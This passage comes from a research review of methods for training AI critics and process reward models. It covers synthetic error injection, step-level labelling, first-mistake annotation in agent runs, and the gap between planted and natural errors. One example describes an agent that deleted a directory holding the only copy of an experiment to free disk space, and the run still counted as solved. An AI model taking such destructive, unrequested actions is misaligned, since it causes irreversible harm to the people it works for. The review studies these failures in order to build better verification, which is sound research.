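The average F1 was 4.1 for the original Llama model, 10.0 after training on 5,000 examples and 19.2 after training on 20,000. Some of the rise may come from the model learning how to give a verdict on each step, but probably not all of it, since the score nearly doubled between 5,000 and 20,000 examples. A score of 19.2 is still low, because a grader could get it by accepting 90% of the correct solutions and locating the error in only 11% of the faulty ones.

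For comparison, Zheng and colleagues tested two graders also based on Llama 3.1 but trained on mathematical solutions. These scored 26.6 and 28.4. Their advantage came from the two easier sets of problems. On the two hardest, Chi and Wang's grader scored 18.6 and 16.0, about the same as the other two. Training on logic seems to have helped it with mathematics, but all three graders did poorly on the hard problems.

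Recomputing steps is a sensible way to remove an obvious giveaway. But the paper has no comparison with a grader trained on the same chains without recomputed steps, so the results don't show how much recomputing helped.

Chi and Wang also gave 100 of their generated chains to general-purpose models. GPT-5 judged 86.6% of the steps correctly but found the first error in only 57.5% of the chains, while Gemini 3.1 scored 94.1% and 82.5%, so the errors were not trivial to spot. Chi and Wang conclude that finding the first error takes more than judging each step. The gap between the two scores is weak evidence for this, because finding the first error requires several correct judgements in a row. If a model had an independent 86.6% chance of judging each step correctly, it would get five in a row right only 49% of the time.

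### Asking a language model for a mistake

A language model can also corrupt an essay or a medical explanation, because it needs only an answer and an instruction, not the strictly formatted facts and rules that a prover requires. *EST-PRM* (2026) prompts a model to change one step near the middle of a mathematical solution, make the later steps follow from the mistake, and preserve the "exact style, formatting, and tone" of the original. The corrupted solution should have much the same structure as Chi and Wang's chains, but the model may not follow the prompt.

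Most generators also specify the type of error. *EviGen* (2026) does this to train a verifier for step-by-step clinical explanations. GPT-4o-mini wrote 30 faulty versions of each correct explanation, corrupting between three and seven random steps and giving each corruption one of five labels. The other steps kept the label "correct", even if they relied on a corrupted one. Chi and Wang would have marked the steps that relied on a corrupted one as wrong, so graders trained on the two datasets would learn different definitions of a wrong step.

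In *FormalRx*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) generated errors in translations of mathematical statements into Lean, a language that a proof-checking program can read. The team reviewed about 2,000 mistranslations and sorted the errors into 28 types. One type results from the way Lean subtracts natural numbers (whole numbers from zero up). In Lean, 3 − 5 = 0, so a formula can look right on paper but mean something else in Lean. The team then gave Claude Sonnet 4 a correct translation and asked which types of error could occur in it. For each of those types, the model wrote a faulty version, noted where the error was and explained it. The original translation serves as the correction.

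A developer can also train a model to write bugs. *SWE-at-Scale* (2026) trains a model on real bug fixes in reverse. The model sees the repaired file and learns to produce the edit that restores the bug. In another version of the method, one model describes a pattern of bug and a second model makes the edit. The second model receives ordinary editing instructions that don't mention a bug, so that what it has learned about how bugs usually look doesn't influence the result. *Hide and Seek with LLMs* (2025) instead trains the error-writer in competition with a critic.

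### Removing harmless, mislabelled and obvious errors

A model asked for a mistake may produce a harmless edit, an error of a different type or something too crude to be useful. In code, the usual way to detect harmless edits is to run the program. Yang and colleagues ran each project's existing tests and kept an edit only if it made a previously passing test fail. *WitnessGym* (2026) gives its bug-writing agent a particular command that must fail because of the new bug. The agent can run the command at most three times and normally may not edit the tests, since breaking a test would be an easy way to make the command fail.

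This filter also discards real bugs that the project's tests miss, which are the ones a critic would be most useful for finding.

By contrast, Foster, Harper and colleagues (2025), in *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta*, kept faulty versions that passed the existing tests, because they wanted new tests for privacy bugs that the existing ones would miss. They therefore had no failing test to prove that an edit had done any harm. A quarter of the 9,095 versions were trivially identical to the original code, and the team used a second prompt to ask a model whether the others behaved differently. This check alone caught only 47% of the harmless edits, but simple preprocessing raised the figure to 96%.

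Finding wrong labels requires another check. *SeaPO* (2025) uses one prompt to insert a named error and another to ask whether the answer now contains it. Wang and colleagues first discarded faulty translations that Lean could not compile, then had Claude Sonnet 4 classify the remaining errors again. The first filter reduced about 70,000 candidates to 56,673, and the second reduced them to 52,521. The same model wrote and classified the errors, so it could have made the same mistake twice, but a manual check of 200 examples found 98% of the labels correct.

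| Source | Method | Condition for keeping an error | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Rules edit the code | A working test fails | 40.2% |
| Yang and colleagues | A model inserts a bug on request | A working test fails | 56.0% |
| Yang and colleagues | A model rewrites a function from its description | A working test fails | 35.0% |
| Foster and colleagues | A model writes a privacy bug | A model judges that the behaviour has changed | 51% |
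| Wang and colleagues | A model inserts a listed error into a translation | The code compiles and the label passes a second check | About 75% |

These percentages are not a ranking of the methods' quality, because the conditions differ and a low share may reflect poor test coverage. Foster and colleagues also counted only versions that had compiled and passed the existing tests.

Errors can survive all of these checks and still be too easy to spot. *FormalRewardBench* (Ulusan, Akbudak and colleagues, 2026), a test for graders built from faulty Lean proofs, filtered out superficial errors such as a stray symbol. For most of the proofs, Lean had to be able to read the proof but reject its reasoning. OpenAI's contractors had to meet a stricter condition, since a current critic had to miss the bug at least once in three attempts.

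### How closely generated errors resemble real ones

Automatic generation lets a developer decide where an error goes, how common each type is and how it is labelled. It doesn't ensure that the errors match those models make in ordinary work. Chi and Wang adjusted their mix so that no type would dominate, yet 54% of their examples involve confusing "and", "or" and "either but not both", because the rule templates produce these errors easily. They acknowledge that the templates limit the variety of errors and that their method best suits subjects with an explicit logical form.

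Wang and colleagues also tested their critic on natural errors, which experts had found in two published collections of translations. Its recall was 83.6% on generated errors and 65.4% on natural ones. Recall fell further for the same model without training on generated errors, from 87.3% to 64.0%, so the drop may have occurred because the natural errors were harder to find, not because the generated training data failed. The training raised F1, which combines precision and recall, by 0.048 on generated errors and 0.031 on natural ones.

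Research on code gives more direct evidence of how closely generated errors resemble real ones. In *BugPilot*, Sonwane, White and colleagues (2025) compared two ways of getting bugs from the same agent, a model that can edit files and run programs. They either asked it to introduce a bug, or asked it to add a feature without breaking anything and kept the result if a test failed. The requested bugs were mostly of two kinds, errors in keeping track of a program's state and unintended changes to shared data. The accidental bugs were spread more evenly across types, closer to the mix in bugs from human programmers, although a language model sorted the bugs into types. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 found the accidental bugs harder to fix, while GPT-4o found the requested ones harder.

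Accidental bugs also gave better training results than requested ones, though in models that learned to fix bugs, not in critics. Yang and colleagues trained such models on equal amounts of data from each method and tested them on real software problems. The model trained on requested bugs solved 5.7%, while the one trained on faulty rewrites, which contained bugs nobody had asked for, solved 8.8%. A model trained on rule-made bugs did about as well, at 8.6%, so an error doesn't have to arise naturally to be useful for training.

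Sonwane and colleagues' accidental bugs are natural errors produced on demand, so they are a useful compromise for a developer who can't collect enough errors from ordinary work. But the developer no longer chooses the type or location of each bug. The new features added an average of 416 lines of code, and a failed test does not show which of those lines caused the failure.

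## How are real failures collected and labelled?

Models make plenty of natural errors, but a wrong final answer or a failed test doesn't show which step was at fault. Developers can pay people to read every step or use software to infer which one was wrong.

### People marking each step

OpenAI's PRM800K is the best-known collection of human labels for individual solution steps. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) had a version of GPT-4 write solutions to hard mathematics problems, one step per line. Labellers marked a step positive if it was correct and reasonable, negative if it was incorrect or unreasonable, or neutral if, for example, it was technically valid but a poor idea. The training set contains about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems.

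In one of the problems, the denominator of a fraction is 7 less than 3 times the numerator, and the fraction equals 2/5. In the solution, x stands for the numerator, and the working correctly reaches 5x = 6x − 14. If the next line were "x = 7", a labeller would mark that line negative, because x is 14.

The team preferred to have people label solutions with a wrong final answer that its current process reward model had rated highly, since that grader must have misjudged at least one step in each. The team also retrained the grader several times during the project. CriticGPT's contractors later applied the same principle by planting bugs that a current critic could miss, whereas the PRM800K team selected errors that had occurred naturally. In a simulation where a large grader supplied the labels instead of people, this kind of selection was about 2.6 times as data-efficient as labelling solutions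 at random. The drawback is that wrong answers are much more common in PRM800K than in the model's ordinary work.

The labels also stop at the first error. Lightman and colleagues did this to limit the cost of labelling and to simplify the comparison with graders trained on final answers. Stopping there also avoids the question of whether a step that follows correctly from a mistake is itself correct. But a critic meant to list every fault in an answer learns nothing from these labels about faults after the first.

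### Continuing the solution from each step

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, replaced the labellers with repeated attempts by a model. Their software cuts a solution off after a given step, has the model finish it eight times, and compares the eight final answers with the known one. The step can then get either of two labels:

soft label = successful continuations / all continuations

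hard label = 1 if at least one continuation succeeds, otherwise 0

Wang, Li and colleagues trained on hard labels because they were simpler to implement, and labelled about 440,000 solutions without human annotation. These labels measure a step's potential to lead to the right answer rather than whether the step is correct. They acknowledge that judging steps this way introduces some noise.

*Understanding Chain-of-Thought in LLMs through Information Theory* (2024) reproduces a real error by a small Llama model. The model had to calculate 3x + 2y for x = 51,290 and y = 90,718, but it got 3x wrong by 100 and carried the mistake into the total. The counts of successful continuations below are invented.

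| Step | Is the step correct? | Successes out of 8 | Soft label | Hard label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3x = 153,770 | No, 3x is 153,870 | 2 | 0.25 | Correct |
| 2y = 181,436 | Yes | 0 | 0 | Wrong |
| 3x + 2y = 335,206 | No, it uses the wrong value of 3x | 0 | 0 | Wrong |

After the first step, two continuations redo the multiplication and reach the right total, so the hard label marks the incorrect step as correct. After the second step, every continuation uses the wrong value of 3x and reaches a wrong total, so the label marks a correct doubling of y as wrong. A grader trained on these labels would learn to place the first error one step too late.

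Running more continuations doesn't solve this. If the model recovers from a wrong step one time in ten, at least one of eight continuations will succeed about 57% of the time (1 − 0.9⁸), and at least one of sixteen about 81% of the time. The extra attempts therefore make the hard label on the wrong step less reliable. They make the label more reliable for a correct step in a problem so hard that the model finishes it only one time in ten, because all eight continuations from that step would fail 43% of the time. But both steps have the same success rate, so no number of continuations can tell them apart.

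*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compares hard labels with the human labels in PRM800K. The two matched on only 61% to 67% of steps, depending on which model wrote the continuations. Bigger models did no better. A model with 32 billion parameters reached 63%, while a mathematics model with 1.5 billion reached about 66%. One plausible reason is that a stronger model more often reaches the right answer despite a wrong step.

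Their first correction has a language model read each successful continuation. If a later step explicitly corrects the step being labelled, the continuation counts as a failure for that step. This raised agreement with the human labels to 67–71%. This correction can't fix the label of a correct step whose continuations all fail, because a later failure is not evidence about the earlier step. For those steps, the team trains a grader on the labels, replaces any label that differs sharply from the grader's score, and trains again.

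On ProcessBench, which tests finding the first error in mathematical solutions, the average F1 was 30.4 with the raw labels, 44.3 after the first correction and 57.4 after both corrections. The first correction had improved label accuracy by less than three percentage points on the data used in this comparison, so which labels are wrong seems to matter at least as much as how many are wrong.

A grader trained on noisy labels can still be good enough to choose among answers. Wang, Li and colleagues tested this by selecting from 256 answers to each of 500 hard problems. The strongest model they tested scored 47.0% with their grader and 45.4% with majority voting.

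### How recent graders get their labels

Developers still use continuations, but with adjustments. *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026) treats a step as less reliable if only a few of its continuations succeeded, and uses the average success rate to judge how much to trust a solution's labels. *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026) compares a step's success rate with that of the step before it. The first step has none before it, so it needs a success rate of at least 0.5. That rule would correctly reject 3x = 153,770 in the table, but it would still wrongly reject the doubling of y. People who reviewed 450 of these labels changed 46, or about 10%. They were correcting existing labels, so they may have missed some mistakes that they would not have made themselves.

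Another option is to ask a capable language model to label the steps. *PRO-Step* (2026) does this for models that answer questions by searching for documents, and a human audit of 50 runs agreed with 84% of the labels. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how much agreement would arise by chance. Researchers often correct for this with Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

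A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If two labellers each mark 90% of steps correct at random, they will agree on about 82% of steps, so an observed agreement of 84% would give a kappa of only 0.11. In the audits for *PRO-Step*, kappa was 0.82 for steps that gave an answer, 0.52 for searches and 0.12 for reasoning steps, where the labeller had to judge whether a thought added anything useful. Reasoning steps made up only a tenth of the audit, but their labels are very unreliable.

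The labelling instructions also determine which steps count as "bad". *VersaPRM* (2025), which extends step labels beyond mathematics, sorts steps into good, OK and bad. A step that takes a lot of effort to verify counts as bad, even if it is true. A grader trained on these labels learns to penalise steps that are hard to verify as well as mistakes.

For formal mathematics, a proof checker can supply the labels. *LeanPRM* (2026) translates each step into Lean and marks it correct if Lean accepts it. In one example, the solution uses the fact that x − y divides xᵐ − yᵐ, but the translation names the library result in a form that the installed version doesn't accept, so the sound step is labelled "theorem misapplication". The grader also flags steps that are true but unjustified, whereas ProcessBench ignores a missing justification unless it affects the solution's validity. The paper suggests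 that this difference explains most of the grader's shortfall on ProcessBench, but doesn't test this.

Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) use no step labels or known answers in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*. They place a plus or minus sign after each step and look at the probability a language model gives to each sign. Suppose the model gives "plus" a probability of 0.9 after the first step and 0.2 after the second. The score for "the first error is at step 2" is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. They score several solutions together and train a grader to choose the positions with high scores. The grader was up to 15 percentage points more accurate at finding first errors than the same language model scoring each solution separately. The method is limited because its training signal comes from the model's own probabilities, so a wrong step will look correct if the model gives "plus" a high probability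 after it.

### Marking the first mistake in an agent's run

An agent's run is harder to label than a worked solution because it can last a couple of hundred steps, many of which only gather information. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied 2,518 runs and released a labelled collection called TRAVERSE. Of these runs, 1,851 were attempts at tasks in a computer terminal, 565 at software repairs and 102 at biological data analysis. Each step contains the agent's thought, its action and the environment's response, and only the thought and the action can contain errors.

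A step counts as an error if it meets three conditions:

- The agent commits to a decision that changes something, as opposed to just reading a file.
- The decision is wrong on the evidence the agent had at the time, without hindsight.
- It sends the task away from any path that could still solve it.

The annotators presumably applied the third condition loosely. Taken literally, it would mean that no run could recover from a marked mistake, but 343 runs with a marked mistake still solved the task.

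This condition also excludes harm that doesn't interfere with the task. In one run, the agent ran out of disk space and deleted the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment, but the run still counted as solved. In a separate safety audit, a model checked candidate actions and flagged 65 as unsafe, 54% of which were in steps labelled correct. A critic trained only on these labels would learn to accept such actions.

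Two annotators independently looked for the first mistake in every run. A third settled disagreements, and the team discarded the few runs that remained unresolved. The first two annotators' kappa was 0.77 on whether a run had gone wrong and 0.73 on where, which is good agreement for such long runs. It may be somewhat inflated, because the annotation tool for the biology runs displayed suggestions from a language model. Annotators were told to check each step themselves, but two people can still agree because they read the same suggestion.

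About 43% of the failed runs had no single first mistake, because the failure built up gradually. The published counts imply that more than 500 of the 1,328 terminal and software runs labelled as free of mistakes failed their tasks. This is a serious gap in the training data, because a critic trained on these labels learns to report nothing about those failures.

### Root faults and the mistakes that follow

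The team then had Gemini 3.1 Pro sort the marked mistakes from the terminal and software runs by type. The researchers had fixed 88 categories in advance, grouped into ten families, and the 6,967 mistakes fell into 78 of them. The model also labelled each mistake as either a root fault, meaning a new error, or a consequence of an earlier one.

Suppose an agent wrongly assumes that a library is available. Its program crashes, so it runs the same command again, edits the wrong file and announces that the task is finished. These four mistakes have one cause, but they would get four different labels: a false assumption, a repeated action, a wrong target and a premature finish.

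The last column of this table is calculated from the published figures.

| Family | Share of all mistakes | Share of the family that are root faults | Share of all root faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | 45% | 35% | 35% |
| Planning | 24% | 46% | 24% |
| Reasoning | 11% | 69% | 16% |
| Tools and environment | 7% | 75% | 11% |
| The other six families | 13% | 45% | 13% |

The 6,967 mistakes came from roughly 1,100 runs, and only about 45% of the mistakes were root faults. The raw count therefore overstates the number of separate causes in the data, and the spread of types overstates their variety. Training a critic on every marked mistake would also give it many examples of failed commands, which the environment often reports anyway, and relatively few of the false beliefs behind them.

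Mistakes also cluster within runs. In the software runs, the next step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. In the terminal runs, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%. Rahman and colleagues interpret this as errors spreading from step to step. But part of the gap is probably due to pooling easy and hard tasks, since an agent will make many mistakes on a task that is too hard for it, even if none of them causes the next.

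### How well frontier models find the first mistake

The team gave six large general models a selection of the runs and asked each model to find the earliest mistake. The first two rows of this table cover only runs that had gone wrong and count only exact matches. The third shows how well the models judged the simpler question of whether a run had gone wrong at all, scored with the version of F1 that combines precision and recall. The last row is a baseline, calculated as the F1 of a judge that flags every run.

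| | Software repairs | Terminal tasks | Biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best at finding the first mistake | 26.8% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 32.3% (GPT-5.5) | 63.2% (GPT-5.5) |
| Worst at finding it | 7.2% (Claude Opus 4.6) | 22.7% (Qwen 3.5) | 36.8% (DeepSeek V4 Pro) |
| Best F1 for detecting a faulty run | 69.9 | 88.2 | 80.0 |
| F1 from flagging every run | 67.5 | 85.7 | 54.3 |

The models often picked a step close to the mistake. GPT-5.5 named the exact step in 21.9% of the faulty software runs and came within three steps in 48.7%. Some near misses may be reasonable disagreements about where a mistake begins, since the human annotators also disagreed at times. Mistakes were probably easier to locate in the biology runs because those runs were much shorter.

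Rahman and colleagues conclude that detecting a failure is much easier than locating it. This is less convincing for software and terminal tasks, where the best judges barely beat one that flags every run as faulty. On software repairs, GPT-5.5 caught 82% of the faulty runs, but only 61% of the runs it flagged were faulty. Claude Opus 4.6 missed more than two-thirds of the faulty runs. Newer models may do better. Scout, a small verifier that the team trained on these runs, outperformed the judges.

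### Whether error types are reliable

To check the classification, the team had a second model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, sort the same mistakes. Agreement between the two models, measured by kappa, was 0.66 for the ten families and 0.64 for telling root faults from consequences, but only 0.30 for the individual categories. Both models come from Google, so they may have similar biases that raise these figures.

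The low figure is unsurprising because the category definitions overlap. An agent that wrongly assumes a library is installed could fit "false assumption", which belongs to the reasoning family, or "wrong environment assumption" or "unchecked state", which belong to tools and environment. Rahman and colleagues sensibly base their conclusions on the families. The count of 78 observed types is best read as the number of labels the first model used, since another model would have sorted the mistakes differently. A developer who wanted to hold one fine category out of training would struggle to tell which examples belonged to it.

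Pham, Le and Luu (2026), in *GRACE*, derived their error categories from the errors themselves. They studied answers based on supplied documents and counted a reasoning step as faulty if the documents didn't support it. The model Qwen3.5-27B wrote free-form criticisms of more than 30,000 faulty steps. Software grouped similar criticisms into 138 clusters, which the researchers merged into eight categories. Four concern the use of evidence, such as attaching a fact to the wrong person, and four concern inference, such as drawing too strong a conclusion.

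The software first put almost all errors of logic into a single cluster of 10,700 criticisms, and the team needed a more specific prompt to divide it into the inference categories.

Pham and colleagues then tested whether the eight categories only reflected how one model writes. They had a second model, Gemma-4-31B, criticise the same steps, and assigned each criticism to the nearest existing cluster. Most categories' shares changed little, but reversed reasoning fell from 25.7% of the inference errors to 13.3%. This test could not reveal new categories, because every criticism had to go into an existing one. In a better test, they repeated the whole process with Gemma and arrived at the same eight categories. People again did the final merging, so the result depends partly on their judgement, but it is decent evidence that the broad categories don't just reflect one model's writing. It is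 still uncertain how common each type of error is.

Trained annotators labelled a test set of 437 answers, chosen because model judges had disagreed about them. The annotators' agreement (kappa) was 0.82 on whether a step was faulty and 0.75 on its category, so people can apply a short list of error types fairly consistently, even to difficult cases. Of the answers with at least one faulty step, 49.5% still reached the correct final result.

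Giving a judge the list of categories also seemed to help it detect faults. Without the list, Gemma's F1 fell from 77.5 to 68.8 and Qwen's from 74.6 to 68.7. However, the prompt without the list also called for only a verdict, not a category. The annotators had used the same list, so it may have helped mainly by showing the judges what counted as a fault.

### Whether labels by type improve a grader

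*Error Typing for Smarter Rewards* (Pala, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) tested this in training. Its grader, PathFinder-PRM, first predicts whether a step contains a mathematical error and whether it is inconsistent with the question or earlier steps. It then uses both predictions to score the step. Most of the training data came from PRM800K, where people had marked steps as negative without giving an error type, so the team had a language model add the types.

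They compared this grader with one that predicted a single general error before scoring, and with one that scored each step directly. They tested on ProcessBench and on PRMBench, which includes subtler faults such as circular logic. They also ran a search in which the grader chose each next step of a solution.

| Version | ProcessBench | PRMBench | Guided search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two error types | 69.5 | 67.7 | 48.3 |
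| One general error label | 67.0 | 67.3 | 45.4 |
| Direct score | 67.6 | 64.9 | 45.5 |

Separating the types helped on all three measures, but the evidence is weak. The difference on PRMBench is only 0.4 points. The guided-search score averages six sets of problems, and nearly all of its 2.9-point gain comes from the two smallest sets, which have 30 and 40 problems. On those two sets combined, the version with two types solved six more problems. The gain on ProcessBench is more convincing because it appears on all four of the test's sets, though the tables give only one score per version and no margin of error.

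Adding error types this way also removed some of the most useful examples. The team discarded an example if a person had marked a step as wrong but the language model found no fault in it. Some of those human labels may have been mistaken, but other discarded examples would have contained real errors that the model failed to detect.

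## Why do critics trained on artificial or second-hand errors miss real ones?

A critic trained on artificial or second-hand errors can do very well on new examples from the same source and still miss most of the errors that occur in actual use. The clearest measurements of this come from small bug detectors built before today's large language models.

### Injected bugs and real bugs

He, Beurer-Kellner and Vechev (2022), in *On Distribution Shift in Learning-based Bug Detectors*, worked mainly with CuBERT, a small language model trained on source code. They trained it to detect one kind of bug at a time, such as variable misuse, where a programmer writes the wrong variable, like "start" instead of "end". For this bug, half of the training functions were correct, and in the other half a program had replaced one variable with another at random.

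The team gave the detector three tests:

1. On fresh functions made in the same way, it was close to perfect.
2. The team then replaced the injected bugs with real ones from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Precision fell by 7% and recall by 56%.
3. Finally, they added a large amount of correct code, since most functions in a real project have no bug of this kind. Precision was only 3%.

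Precision held up in the second test because half of the functions still had bugs. By my calculation from the published figures, a detector trained this way raises a false alarm on about 5% of correct functions, and the team's realistic test set had only one faulty function in about 180. The first test didn't show that the detector would miss bugs when their source changed, or that most of its alarms would be false when bugs were rare.

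The fall in recall must come from differences in which variables get confused and where, not from a new mix of bug types. This detector covered only variable misuse, and the team found the real bugs by searching project histories for changes that matched the injection rules. A program choosing at random may put a file name where a number belongs, while a programmer is more likely to confuse two variables with similar names and uses.

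### Real bugs at the end of training

To address this, He and colleagues train the detector in two phases. The first uses about 150,000 functions with injected bugs and the same number of correct ones. The second uses a few hundred real bugs and far more correct code. For variable misuse, the second phase had 626 buggy functions and 118,888 correct ones. For wrong operators, such as "less than" in place of "greater than", it had 872 buggy functions and 73,015 correct ones.

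With so much correct code, a detector could lower its training error just by never raising an alarm. The team therefore used a formula called focal loss, which multiplies the usual penalty for each example by

(1 − p)²

where p is the probability that the detector gives to the right verdict. A correct function that it already passes with 99% confidence gets one ten-thousandth of its normal weight, while one at 50% gets a quarter.

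The team compared the remedy with several other ways of using the same data. The counts in this table were calculated from the published precision and recall.

| Training | Variable misuse: bugs caught (of 336) | Alarms | Wrong operator: bugs caught (of 491) | Alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injected bugs only | 119 | about 3,470 | 241 | about 2,490 |
| Real bugs only, among much correct code | 0 | 0 | 127 | 266 |
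| Injected and real bugs together, in one phase | 81 | about 1,430 | 204 | about 1,570 |
| Injected bugs, then more injected bugs among much correct code | 21 | 59 | 29 | 108 |
| Injected bugs, then real bugs among much correct code | 46 | 71 | 216 | 413 |

With the remedy, the detector for wrong operators still catches nine-tenths of the bugs it caught before, while raising only one-sixth as many alarms. For variable misuse, enough of the alarms are now correct to be worth checking, but the detector finds only 14% of the bugs. He et al. preferred high precision because it saves people from checking false alarms. That is sensible for a tool that programmers can ignore, but it would be a bad choice when searching for rare, serious faults.

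A few hundred real bugs were not enough on their own to teach the detector to find misused variables. Training on both real and injected bugs in a single phase didn't work well either. The injected bugs outnumbered the real ones by more than 200 to one, and the researchers think this left the detector with too little to learn from the real ones.

The team also ran the finished detectors on more than a thousand current projects and inspected 100 warnings about variables and 100 about operators. Of the variable warnings, 50 were bugs, 10 were lesser problems such as unused variables, and 40 were false. Of the operator warnings, only 6 were bugs and 80 concerned code quality, mostly comparisons that didn't follow Python's conventions. The detector had learned to report these because its "real bugs" came from fixes in project histories, and programmers fix matters of style as well as bugs.

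I know of no repeat of the three tests with a code model from 2025 or 2026. CuBERT is tiny by current standards, and prior training on code seems to help. After the same two phases, a network without that prior training caught only 4 of the 336 misused variables. Recent critics such as FormalRx and SWE-check show a gap, but its causes are harder to separate.

### Errors planted in a model's own working

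A model that solves a problem step by step can act as its own critic if it notices a mistake and goes back to correct it. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, from December 2025, tests whether training on planted errors can teach models to do this. The Berkeley researchers took the idea from self-driving cars. A system that learns only from good driving can drift towards the edge of its lane, because its training examples never show how to get back. Engineers fixed this by shifting the camera's view in training and teaching the system to steer back to the centre.

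The team used three small open models, Qwen2.5-Math, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2, with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters each. They trained one version of each model on correct solutions only. In the other version's training data, 80% of the solutions were correct and the rest had between one and four planted errors at random positions. To plant an error, the software replaced a correct step with three lines:

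1. a wrong version of the step
2. the words "Ah! I made a mistake"
3. the original, correct step

In one example, the model multiplies 1,234 by 5,678 and has to add 9,872 and 86,380. The software inserts a wrong sum, 106,252, by treating a column that adds up to 9 as if it added up to 10. An admission of the mistake follows, then the correct sum, 96,252. Training taught the model to produce the admission and the correction but not the wrong sum, so it did not practise making mistakes.

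The researchers worked to make the multiplication errors realistic. They read mistakes by Qwen and by a fourth model and sorted them into six kinds. Half of the errors planted in additions were wrong carries, and the rest changed one or two digits or added a small random number. They then adjusted how often each kind appeared to get the fourth model's final accuracy as high as they could.

The second task was Sudoku on a four-by-four grid, where every move had to fill a cell with only one possible number left. Half of the planted errors were invalid moves, and the other half filled a cell whose number the model could not yet know. When the team planted only invalid moves, the models did not learn to correct themselves at all.

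To check the multiplication errors, the team collected 100 solutions in which each model trained on correct work had made a mistake. They stopped each solution just before the mistake and had the software generate 10,000 wrong versions of the next step. The model's exact mistake was among them 95.3% of the time for Qwen, 99.0% for Gemma and 96.0% for Llama.

### From 94% to 8%

The training improved accuracy only a little. On multiplication, the models gained less than five points. On Sudoku, Qwen and Llama gained roughly ten points, and Gemma gained none.

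The team then measured self-correction directly by taking solutions with a mistake, cutting each one off just after the first wrong step and having the model continue. They counted a mistake as recognised if the model's next line was the admission of error, and as corrected if the line after that was right. Some of the mistakes came from the software that had planted the training errors. The others were natural errors made by the version of the model trained only on correct solutions.

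| Model and task | Planted errors recognised | Natural errors recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, Sudoku | 94% | 8% |
| Gemma, multiplication | 83% | 20% |
| Qwen, multiplication | 100% | 78% |

Even in the best case, recognising an error often didn't lead to a correction. On multiplication, Qwen corrected 99% of planted errors but only 40% of natural ones. Its output sometimes flagged a mistake and then repeated the same wrong line. Neither sampling more randomly nor giving the admission and correction more weight in training significantly changed Qwen's results.

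The researchers concluded that the difficulty of checking is not the main reason models miss errors. They had first suspected that checking a multiplication step is about as hard as doing it, so a model that can't do the step can't check it either. They tested this explanation on Sudoku, where checking a move only requires looking at a row, a column and a box, while finding one requires a search. If difficulty of checking were the main obstacle, recognition should have held up better on Sudoku, but for Qwen it collapsed. They note, however, that accuracy improved more on Sudoku for two of the three models.

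### Why near-complete coverage was not enough

The paper's preferred explanation is that a model's natural errors depend on their context in a way that planted errors don't. This seems right to me, partly because of how the coverage check was designed. The check started from steps the model had already got wrong and measured whether the software could have produced the same wrong line there, not whether the training data had often placed errors at such steps.

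By a rough calculation, the planted errors would seldom have matched the model's own. Qwen got 92% of the multiplication problems right after training on correct solutions. Multiplying two four-digit numbers takes seven steps, four products and three sums, so if its mistakes were spread evenly, it got about 1.2% of steps wrong. The software planted errors at random positions, so only about one in 85 would have landed on a step the model would have got wrong anyway. The software would have chosen the same wrong number in only some of those cases.

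A model could therefore do very well in training by flagging any line that differs from what it would have written itself. This catches almost every planted error but misses the model's own mistakes, because redoing the step gives the same wrong answer. The researchers didn't test this mechanism, but it would also explain why the models repeated a wrong line after admitting the mistake.

It can't be all that Qwen learned, since Qwen still recognised 78% of natural errors in multiplication. Those errors came from its sibling, though, so Qwen may not have made some of them itself. The planted errors also matched the natural ones more closely for Qwen than for Gemma. The software gave the model's exact mistake a probability above 15% in 70% of Qwen's cases, against 30% of Gemma's, and Gemma recognised far fewer natural errors. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but the comparison suggests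 that it matters how often the software makes an error, as well as whether it can make it at all. The coverage check tests only the second, and with 10,000 attempts at each step it would almost certainly find an error that the software makes only once in 2,000.

The team tried more complicated ways of choosing where to plant errors, but these did not help. They don't say whether any of these methods targeted the steps the models found hard.

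The team makes the broader claim that these results help explain why reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts, has worked so well for self-correction. The evidence for this is indirect, because they did not train any model with reinforcement learning or on its own natural errors, and so did not show that either would have closed the gap. They cite 2024 work by Kumar and colleagues that found a similar mismatch on harder mathematics problems.

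The experiment is also weaker evidence about separate critics than its title might suggest. It used small models to correct solutions in progress, and each model was particularly bad at catching its own mistakes. A different or larger model may get right a step that the first one got wrong, and can then catch the error by comparison. A critic built from the same model as the solver is more likely to share its blind spots. The tests also didn't measure false alarms, where a model "corrects" a step that was already right.

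### Wrong answers already in the conversation

*Pigeonholing* (Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues, 2026) found that artificial errors helped models a great deal, which seems at first to contradict these results. The paper studied what happens when a conversation already contains a wrong answer. In some tests, the user suggests it ("I think the correct answer is…"), and in others it appears as the model's own earlier reply, sometimes repeated over several turns.

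Models answer less accurately after seeing wrong answers, even ones chosen at random. On a set of graduate-level science questions, the small model Qwen3-4B scored 41% when the conversation contained no wrong answers and 17% after the same wrong answer had appeared three times. Larger models are also affected. On spatial reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 85% to 69% when the user suggested a wrong answer. This matters for any critic, because it must read a faulty answer before criticising it.

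The team then trained three small models by reinforcement learning on multiple-choice questions, with randomly chosen wrong answers inserted into the conversation. The reward depended only on whether the model's final answer was correct. Compared with ordinary reinforcement learning, this raised accuracy by 43% when the wrong answers appeared as the model's own replies and by 60% when they came from the user. These are relative gains, averaged over all the models and tests.

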